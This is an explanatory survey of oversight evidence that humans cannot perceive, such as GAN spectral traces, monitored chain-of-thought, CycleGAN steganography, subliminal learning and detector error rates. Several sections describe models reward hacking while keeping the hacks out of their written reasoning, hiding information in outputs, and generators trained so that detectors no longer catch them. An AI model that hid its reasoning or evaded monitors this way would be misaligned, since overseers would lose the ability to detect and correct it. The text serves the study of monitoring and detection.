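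Small discriminators miss a lack of variety. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with p adjustable numbers can't reliably distinguish the full range of real pictures from a fixed collection whose size grows roughly in proportion to p. A generator could therefore pass by repeating items from a large enough collection. A person looking at one picture would also miss the repetition, but an overseer with enough of the outputs could find it.

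*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that measuring a generator only through a limited class of discriminators lets developers estimate the distance between two distributions from a manageable number of samples. Stricter measures don't allow this. However, a small distance of this kind doesn't mean the two distributions are close in every respect.

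### Losses that target the spectrum

GAN discriminators were worst at enforcing faint detail. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested discriminators without a generator by letting the training signal adjust the pixels of ten pictures directly. The discriminators could correct fine detail when it was strong, but they struggled with any weak frequency, fine or coarse. In natural photographs the finest frequencies are also among the weakest, so discriminators had seemed unable to detect fine detail at all.

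Squared error has the same weakness. Suppose a strong frequency should have an amplitude of 100 and the generator gives it 101, while a faint one should have 0.1 and gets 0.2. The squared errors are 1 and 0.01, so training gains far more from correcting a 1% error in the strong frequency than from correcting a faint one that is twice as strong as it should be. Schwarz and colleagues added a second loss,

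L_S = average over frequencies of (log S_gen − log S_real)²

where S is the power at each frequency, the square of its amplitude. The logarithm makes the loss depend on ratios. In the example, the error in the faint frequency now counts nearly 5,000 times as much as the error in the strong one.

With this loss, small generators trained to reproduce ten pictures stopped producing the excess at the highest frequencies that zero insertion had caused. This qualifies the argument that upsampling peaks are hard to remove, since a generator's filters can learn to cancel them if the loss penalises them enough. Changing the generator's design can also work. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) reports that several GANs avoided the high-frequency mismatch when the researchers replaced zero insertion with ordinary interpolation in only the last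 upsampling step. The resulting pictures easily evaded a detector that relied on the mismatch.

Durall and colleagues had already proposed a penalty for full GAN training in 2020. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives its form as

L_final = L_generator + λ × L_spectral

where λ sets the weight of the spectral term. This term pushes the spectrum of each generated picture towards the average spectrum of real ones. Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, pointed out that this is the wrong target. The photographs of faces they studied fell into two groups with different amounts of fine detail, much like the 2s and 6s above, so a picture with the average spectrum may be unusual. In their tests, the penalty also made training unstable, and only three of five runs reached the planned length without collapsing into repetitive output.

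They instead added a second discriminator that receives only a one-dimensional summary of each picture's spectrum. It has 47 adjustable numbers for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator had to fool both discriminators. Its spectra became more realistic and its pictures became harder to detect from their spectra, with no loss of quality as measured by FID.

Jung and Keuper also proposed a new measure of quality, the cloaking score:

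cloaking score = 1 − 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|

The score is based on the accuracy of a very simple classifier trained to separate real from generated spectra. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance. StyleGAN2, then the best face generator by FID, scored about 0.02 because the classifier was right 99% of the time.

One of the paper's comparisons shows that a model can improve on average and still become easier to detect. Changing the last upsampling layer of LSGAN, a small GAN, and adding more layers after it improved its FID from 18.4 to 15.5 and shrank the gap between the average real and generated spectra by about 70%. But the cloaking score fell from 0.28 to 0.04, which means the classifier's accuracy rose from 86% to 98%.

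These researchers mostly wanted generators that match real data more closely. Schwarz and colleagues treat the spectral excess as a sign that training has failed to learn the data, and Jung and Keuper worry that viewers might see a grid. Jung and Keuper also list easy identification as a separate flaw, so quality was not their only motive. But a developer who cares only about realism still has good reason to adopt such a loss, and a routine upgrade could remove the trace an overseer relies on.

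Schwarz and colleagues found that a discriminator working on the spectrum brought the images from full GANs closer to real photographs, but that a classifier could still easily tell the two apart by their spectra. The experiments used GANs, some of which produced very small images, so today's latent diffusion models may respond differently.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Something similar can happen to evidence that people can read. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

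*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google examined a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

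If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start of training would correspond to these numbers:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. One who read the reasoning carefully would have done better, because it still mentioned most hacks, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

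Google also examined a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, and the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as reinforcement learning goes on.

A team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment, published in March 2025. They used the language model GPT-4o to read a more capable model's reasoning on programming tasks. This monitor caught far more reward hacking than one given only the model's actions. The team then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. A little of this pressure made the model behave better, but with too much, it learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still hacking at a significant rate. *Monitoring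 Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, still cites the work as evidence that reading a model's reasoning has practical value.

Training can have this effect even if no penalty targets shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from moving too far from the starting model's way of writing. The model learned to hack, but its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that the starting model would have written honest-looking reasoning, so keeping that text and changing only the solution led to a smaller penalty.

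### How far the comparison with images goes

In both cases, the developer penalises a sign of a problem rather than the problem itself. Removing the sign can be easier than removing its cause, and training rewards the two equally. The same thing happens when a model is trained on human approval and raters reward answers that merely look correct.

The two cases also differ, most obviously because people can read written reasoning. An overseer can follow an argument and check whether it leads to the final answer, which nobody can do with a faint grid. Reasoning also helps a model reach its answer, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current models rely on it heavily for computation that takes many steps. A generator can drop the grid without making the picture worse, but a model that needs to plan a complicated shortcut in writing may be unable to leave the plan out.

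If a generator matches photographs exactly, its pictures contain no evidence of their origin, but a silent hack is still in the program, where a better test can find it. Google could tell that hacking had increased because it also examined the solutions.

Lost readability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output:

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

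Here X is the prompt, C is the reasoning and Y is the output. The first H term is the uncertainty about the output given only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty given the reasoning as well. The method concentrates on the least informative examples. It substantially restored monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the information available to it) in models that had become harder to read under direct pressure from a monitor. It also improved monitors' predictions on three benchmarks for models that had not been made harder to read. But the formula counts anything in the reasoning that helps predict the output, including patterns a person would not understand, so the benchmark results are more reassuring than a high value of the formula would be.

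### Keeping a detector out of training

Developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains the benefit with an invented example about "aligned" models, which behave as their developers intend.

Suppose a developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, almost every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will probably stay near 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another method, the chance is

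(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

Random retries don't teach the models anything about the test, so passing it means as much as it did before. They do require more computation, because only 18% of models pass and the developer needs between five and six attempts on average.

The result depends on the attempts being independent, which is doubtful when the same people devise all the methods. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard and none of the methods work, and an even chance that 20% of them work, so the average is still 10%. If none work, the developer will keep retrying until a misaligned model happens to pass. Over both cases, the chance that the first passing model is aligned is about 35% instead of 50%. A long series of failures should therefore make the developer more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

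Developers usually look at which versions scored well on the detector, build the next ones from those and keep the highest scorer. This puts the detector back into the training process, though more weakly. Choosing the best of 20 models conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information about the detector (log₂ 20), while training directly against it can adjust every weight in the network thousands of times. The essay argues from experience with ordinary machine learning that overfitting through selection is a much smaller problem than training on the test. That is plausible for a few rounds of selection but less so for hundreds.

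A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that holding a test back is not always the better choice. It writes the chance of success after a pass as odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) ÷ P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor but may raise the second. In the example above, the first factor is 9 and the second is 1/9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test cut the first factor to 1.5 but made 60% of models aligned, the second factor would also be 1.5. The odds after a pass would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69% chance that the model is aligned. So the objection is right in principle, but it is weaker for accidental traces, because training a generator to remove the grid from its pictures does nothing to make them genuine.

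Publishing a detector weakens it in a similar way. Other developers can then add it to their training loss or use it to choose between models, and people who want to avoid detection can use it too. This could happen openly if developers adopted the cloaking score as a standard measure of quality. Each would select the models whose spectra look most like those of photographs, and a detector based on the same spectra would get steadily worse.

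A private detector can also lose value if it relies on the same features as a detector that developers train against. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the full test suite stayed useful because it included more than the two tests that training rewarded the model for passing. An overseer who keeps several detectors out of training needs to know how much they overlap. To find out, a developer could train a model against one of them and measure how much worse the others become at catching the failures that remain.

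## Can an output carry information that only machines can read?

An overseer can have an AI system's complete output and still lack a fact needed to judge it. Suppose a company trains a system to write original novels, and an editor scores each one. The system could take a little-known book and reword it. The editor would notice the copying if they had both books, but they have only the new one, so training rewards the copy as if it were original. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of the novel and credit Christiano with the point that even an overseer cleverer than the system may fail, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

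### Why intelligence is not enough

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. One example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Call it O, and suppose the overseer wants strings of the form

y = O(111x)

where x is a string of bits. A system that chooses x and then applies O has done the task, while a system that outputs 256 random bits has not, but the two outputs look alike. To tell them apart, the overseer would have to search for a suitable x. If x has 128 bits, trying every possibility at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. A more intelligent overseer faces the same search. The system has the answer only because it started from x.

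In this case the system can provide x, and the overseer can compute O(111x) once and compare the result with the output. That doesn't work if the overseer wants strings that are *not* of this form. A comment on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same article, points out that there is then no short proof that an output is good, only a proof that it is bad. Hidden messages raise the same difficulty. Taylor et al. imagine one system that draws cats and another that checks the drawings for secret messages. A well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key, so the checker can't distinguish it from the ordinary noise in a picture.

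One remedy is to let the overseer examine how the system produced its output, but this requires understanding the system's internal workings. Christiano suggested that the system also write a report on each output, such as a list of the books a novel borrows from. Taylor et al. see no clear way to specify a report that would expose kinds of misconduct nobody has thought of.

These are worst cases, built to defeat the overseer. They don't show that ordinary training would ever produce a hidden message.

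### Photographs stored in maps

An image translation method called CycleGAN did produce one, without anyone planning it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.) One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Discriminators penalised outputs that didn't look like real maps or real photographs. A further loss penalised any change after a round trip:

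‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map.

A map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so many different photographs share one correct map. G should therefore have been unable to recover the original photograph from a map, yet its reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found fine texture in the grey area.

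Training rewarded the model for recovering the photograph, while the map only had to pass a discriminator. Storing the photograph's details in faint patterns in the map satisfied both requirements. Schwarz and colleagues later found that discriminators have difficulty with weak frequencies, which may help explain why these patterns survived.

Chu and colleagues then added noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much damage as far stronger noise. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had very little effect. Most of the information therefore lay in faint variation between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression removes this variation first, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. G had also come to depend very little on the visible map. The researchers could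 make it produce a photograph of their choice by changing almost any map imperceptibly.

The hidden signal made the translation both worse and harder to inspect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, explains that the network could recover the photograph without learning the intended relationship, such as which clusters of pixels represent a building. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the leftover detail, so that the loss would no longer favour hiding it.

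### Traits that pass through number sequences

In CycleGAN, the two networks trained together, so each could adapt to the other. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe a typical experiment:

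1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a standing instruction, called a system prompt, such as "You love owls".
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter deletes every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
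5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

Cloud and colleagues' student models often named the teacher model's favorite animal more than the control students did. The team also transmitted misalignment from teacher to student, and found that code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

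Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic result with small open models and tried new traits. The effects were largest for politicians. One model, Qwen, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on control numbers and about 78% after training on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

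### Why the base model matters

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how numbers can carry a preference. Suppose the model's number output is a + b, its liking for owls is a, and both weights start at 0. Fine-tuning one copy, the teacher, on owl stories raises its a to 1, so its number output is also 1. A second copy, the student, starts with both weights at 0 and trains to output the number 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because both affect the number, and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although its training data contained only a number. If different weights controlled numbers and owls, the same data would not have affected the student's liking for owls.

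Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every trait will grow. For example, if the toy model's liking for elephants were a − 2b, the teacher's would be 1 and the student's −0.5. The theorem also has little direct bearing on a teacher that has only a system prompt, since its weights haven't changed.

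Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments required models that shared a base or behaved very similarly. They add that other researchers have since passed a trait between different architectures using ordinary language instead of numbers. The need for a shared base may therefore apply only to some kinds of data.

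### What inspection of the data misses

The filter in the number experiments can remove every word without removing the trait, because no word contains it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's sequences from control sequences, and its AUC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. That conclusion is fair for single sequences and this classifier, but it can't be true of the data as a whole. If both sets came from the same distribution, nothing in the data could make students of the two teachers differ consistently.

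The student also learns from far more than one sequence. If the 0.53 reflects a real difference rather than chance, d′ for one sequence is about 0.11. Averaging the scores of 10,000 independent sequences would multiply d′ by 100, to about 11, enough to identify the teacher almost with certainty. But to build such a classifier, an overseer would need labelled examples from a teacher known to have the trait.

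Researchers have tried several other ways to find or remove the signal in the data:

- *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes a test in which two teachers' answers contained identical number values. They differed only in where the items were split and how many there were. The students still depended on which teacher had produced their data, although the remaining effect ran opposite to the trait.
- *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teachers paraphrase ordinary text, with strict checks that the meaning stayed the same. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.
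- *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate which parts of the training data caused a behaviour. Most of them found the most influential tokens, but students trained on the supposedly least influential ones sometimes acquired as much of the trait as students trained on a random selection.

An overseer who tests the student instead may look for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each teacher raised the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald".

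A model can also keep a trait that no longer shows in its behaviour. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten students, each trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The tenth student mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers under the model's usual system prompt and in none without it. Even without the prompt, its internal activity was shifted toward that of the original teachers on every question. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical trait may not last as long.

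### How general is subliminal learning?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In the paper's experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

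*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that the effect depended less on LoRA in a newer model. As the LoRA rank rose from 8 to 256, the average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait fell only from 3.87 to 3.42. Students fully fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher that favored cats also generated cats more often than the original model did. The studies used different models and measures, so the limits of the effect remain uncertain, but it no longer seems to be purely a product of LoRA.

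The evidence is weakest for the traits that matter most. Nearly all the follow-up work uses harmless preferences, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that misalignment could not be reliably passed on in the models it studied. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat Cloud and colleagues' main experiments exactly, because the company has withdrawn the fine-tuning service they used.

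### Looking for the trait in the weights

Egan and colleagues search the student's weights instead of the data, and their method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. They have one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune a copy of the base model on each. If the teacher's trait enters every dataset, it should change all the copies in much the same way, whereas the skills for each task should vary. They estimate the trait's direction in the space of weights as

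û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the changes along one direction, a skill, average 6 with a variance of 10, and those along another, the trait, average 1 with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 0.6 for the skill and 100 for the trait. The smaller but steadier change now dominates.

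The overseer can then exaggerate the change in this direction and read what the model writes. In tests with animal preferences, the exaggerated models mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated questions, which a person can easily notice. Reading these replies is essential because the method returns a direction even when there is no trait. The method requires access to the teacher and to the student's weights.

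### Information that a given observer can use

A number sequence can contain plenty of information about its teacher and still tell a human reader nothing. Shannon information, the standard measure, can't express this difference because it counts everything that an observer with unlimited ability could extract. Usable information counts only what a given class of observers, V, can extract:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

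X is the output and Y is the fact to predict. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal of Y that any observer in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve with X.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and adds a faint grid to a picture if it lands heads. Before seeing the picture, nobody can guess the result with better than 50% accuracy, so the average surprisal is 1 bit. A program that can always tell whether the grid is there reduces this to 0, so the picture gives it 1 bit of usable information about the coin. A person who can't see the grid stays at 1 bit and gains no usable information. If enlarging the picture lets that person judge correctly 75% of the time, and they express 75% confidence, their average surprisal falls to 0.81 bits and they gain 0.19 bits of usable information. Enlarging the picture makes more of its information usable without adding any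 Shannon information.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this idea to look for hidden content in a language model's written reasoning. The usual way to detect steganography is to compare a message with innocent ones, but nobody has a collection of model reasoning that is known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much the reasoning helps two readers. The "receiver" may be able to decode hidden content, and the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. They replace surprisal with a score on a chosen task, such as accuracy, so each reader's usable information is its best score with the reasoning minus its best score without it. The steganographic gap is

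Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

and the normalised gap is Δ ÷ I_receiver.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each get 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions right without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the receiver gets 90%, and a sentinel that can't decode it still gets 50%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel none, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 1. If the sentinel works out some of the code and reaches 70%, the gap falls to 20 points and the normalised gap to 0.5.

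The two readers need similar starting scores. A sentinel that gets 90% right without help would gain nothing even from reasoning in plain English, and the formula would again give a normalised gap of 1.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden reasoning they had created themselves, because current models showed only early signs of the ability to hide reasoning. In one test, they encoded a growing share of the words with a simple cipher before showing the reasoning to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as that share grew.

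In another, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using private codewords. A receiver that had learned four codewords gained 52 percentage points from its own reasoning. A sentinel that had learned none of them gained about 4 points, a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that had learned two gained 37 points, a gap of 0.29. Giving a sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap, and the sentinel explicitly worked out the codewords more often.

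The size of the gap depends on the task the overseer chooses. When a cipher changed words but left digits alone, the sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve arithmetic problems, so the gap was close to zero. The gap was large for detecting remarks that the model was being evaluated. An overseer who measured the gap only on arithmetic would have missed those remarks.

The measure can also fail if researchers don't elicit each model's best performance. Underestimating the sentinel's ability makes innocent reasoning look suspicious. A real gap can be hidden if the receiver's ability is underestimated, which could happen if the receiver deliberately does badly on the test. A positive gap doesn't show intent, since the sentinel may be the weaker reader, although a gap that persists across several strong sentinels is better evidence of a code. The method also misses information that takes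 effect only after the test ends. This makes subliminal learning a difficult case, because the numbers affect the student through training and the effect appears later, on an unrelated question.

The comparison is also between two machines. In a final experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, the correct decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The researchers rewarded the model for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. With the summaries, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time. The sentinel had started lower and so gained more, giving a normalised gap of −1. By this measure nothing was hidden, because any capable model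 could use the tone. A loan officer reading a single summary might still miss the tone's influence. To find information that people can't use, the sentinel would have to be a person or a model limited to what people can understand, which Anwar and colleagues suggest as one way to fix the standard.

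## When should an overseer rely on evidence that people cannot check?

When people cannot check a detector's flag by looking or listening, an overseer should decide how much to trust it based on the detector's error rates and how common AI-generated items are in the material it checks.

### How often a flag is correct

Suppose readers send a newspaper 10,000 pictures, and 1% of them are AI-generated. The newspaper's detector catches 95% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It flags 95 of the 100 generated pictures but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 genuine pictures, and about 91% of its flags would be correct. The general rule is

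odds(generated, given a flag) = [hit rate ÷ false positive rate] × odds(generated)

The table gives the share of flags that are correct when the detector catches 95% of generated items.

| Share of items that are generated | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

Developers often test detectors on an even mix of real and generated items. In such a test, 95% of the weaker detector's flags would be correct, but the share would be much lower for pictures sent in by a newspaper's readers.

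If the newspaper doesn't know what share of its pictures are generated, it can estimate this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of pictures flagged, then dividing by the hit rate minus the false positive rate. Here that is (5.9% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 1%. But if the true false positive rate were 5.5%, the same share flagged would give an estimate of only about 0.45%. When generated items are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the estimate wrong by a large proportion.

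### What a second check adds

Suppose the newspaper runs a second detector with the same error rates and acts only on pictures that both flag. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second will confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and 25 of the 495 wrong ones, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 16% to 78%. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 16%.

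Detectors often share mistakes because they learned from similar data or respond to the same file compression. In *Don't Guess, Escalate*, a position paper on media forensics, Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) argue that any system that combines detectors should allow for such correlations. An overseer can measure the correlation between two detectors by running both on the same genuine pictures. If each wrongly flags 5% of the pictures and their errors are independent, both will flag about 0.25%. A much higher figure means that a second flag adds less evidence than it appears to.

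A human reviewer can also serve as the second check. The table shows the expected results if people reviewed the newspaper's 590 flagged pictures as accurately as people did in two studies described earlier, assuming that their errors are independent of the detector's.

| Second check | Correct flags confirmed (of 95) | Wrong flags confirmed (of 495) | Share of confirmed flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
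| Independent detector | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Detector that repeats 60% of the first one's false flags | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| People in Nebioglu and colleagues' test | 61 | 141 | 30% |
| People in Cooke and colleagues' test | 37 | 175 | 17% |

Reviewers who performed as close to chance as the participants in Cooke and colleagues' study would reject more than half of the correct flags, and the flags they confirmed would be only slightly more likely to be correct than unreviewed ones. But if the items were articles and the reviewer did as well as the experienced chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study, about 82% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

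### People who see the detector's answer

Reviewers usually know what the detector concluded, so their judgement isn't independent. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, with 15,016 participants in two online studies. In one, people judged a video, saw a leading detector's prediction and could then change their answer. People and the detector were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the prediction were more accurate than people or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

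Those deepfakes are now old, and people were about as accurate as the detector, which favoured combining the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People would score roughly 69% if they took the advice about four times in five, whether or not it was right, and otherwise kept their own answer.

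A reviewer who can't perceive a trace is in much the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, so asking them to look at the picture again is a poor use of their time. They can do more by investigating what the detector can't measure, such as who sent the picture, whether the sender has the original camera file, and whether anyone else photographed the same event.

### Reasons that people can dispute

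Amy Dawel, who led the study that trained people to recognise AI faces, argues for keeping human judgement central. She told the Australian National University that algorithms' decisions remain opaque and that benchmarks have revealed serious weaknesses in the algorithms. She wants methods that are "ethical and explainable". An explanation lets an accused person respond. If an examiner says that a profile photograph looks too symmetrical to be real, its owner can supply others, but a score of 0.97 doesn't show the owner what to dispute.

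The opposing argument is that a reason can be understandable and still be bad. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study gave reasons for their verdicts but did barely better than chance. Being able to dispute a judgement helps people correct it later but doesn't make the initial judgement more accurate.

People rely on many measurements that they can't confirm with their own senses. For example, they trust a scale to detect that a parcel is a gram too heavy, and anyone can test the scale with a known weight. An overseer can similarly test a detector on recordings whose origin is certain. This test is harder to design, because a detector that works on studio recordings may fail on phone calls. Still, people can dispute a measurement they can't perceive if they have access to the instrument and suitable test material.

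Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is compatible with this approach because it doesn't require overseers to perceive the evidence themselves. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Understanding a speech detector's limits would include knowing how often it flags genuine voices after a messaging app has compressed them.

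Letting reviewers override a detector can also do harm if they do so whenever a fake looks convincing. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake, so this safeguard is also weaker than it would be if their errors were independent.

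The article covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not labels on music.

### Making a trace visible

Some traces that people can't perceive in the original file are easy to see in a graph. The spectral peaks in generated music are a good example, because a calculation predicts where they should be. An examiner could present them as follows.

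1. Work out the possible frequencies from the suspected generator's design, before looking at the recording. For an audio decoder that produces 44,100 samples per second with a total stride of 8, they include 5.5125, 11.025 and 16.5375 kHz.
2. Average the spectrum over the whole track and subtract a smooth curve, so that narrow peaks stand out from the music.
3. Make the same graph for genuine recordings of similar music in the same file format.
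4. Give the recording, the comparison tracks and the software to the other side, so that they can repeat the analysis.

Fixing the frequencies in advance matters because genuine recordings contain stray tones. For example, many old cathode-ray televisions whistle at 15.625 kHz, which a microphone in the same room can pick up. Suppose ordinary recordings have stray peaks at 2% of frequencies. If stray peaks occur independently, the chance of finding one at all three predicted frequencies is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. This figure could be much too low, because peaks from a single source often come at regular intervals, but it can be checked against the comparison recordings.

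The graph lets people inspect the measurement, but it doesn't show whether the detector used the peaks. To test that, the examiner can filter out the peaks and run the detector again, then do the same with equally narrow bands elsewhere in the spectrum. If the score falls sharply only when the peaks are removed, they probably caused the original score. Even then, the peaks are evidence only that a decoder processed the sound, and recordings of human performances can pick up such traces too.

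A written explanation from a language model, such as those FOX supplies, gives the overseer much less to check, because it may have nothing to do with the score. Boato and colleagues hope that AI systems will explain technical findings clearly to judges and journalists. They also want a record of the detectors the system ran, with their versions, settings and order. The record is better protection against error than the explanation, because an opposing expert could use it to repeat the analysis and could get a different result.

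Many of the detectors that work best on unfamiliar generators combine thousands of numbers from a general vision network, so they have no single feature to plot. The overseer has to rely on measured error rates for these detectors.

### Conditions that favour reliance

An overseer has a stronger case for acting on evidence that nobody can perceive when:

- somebody can explain what causes the feature;
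- the overseer has measured the false positive rate on the kind of material they actually check;
- developers haven't trained generators against the feature or used it to choose between them;
- the item has gone through little processing since someone generated it;
- the overseer can reverse the action;
- the person affected can appeal, and whoever hears the appeal will consider other evidence.

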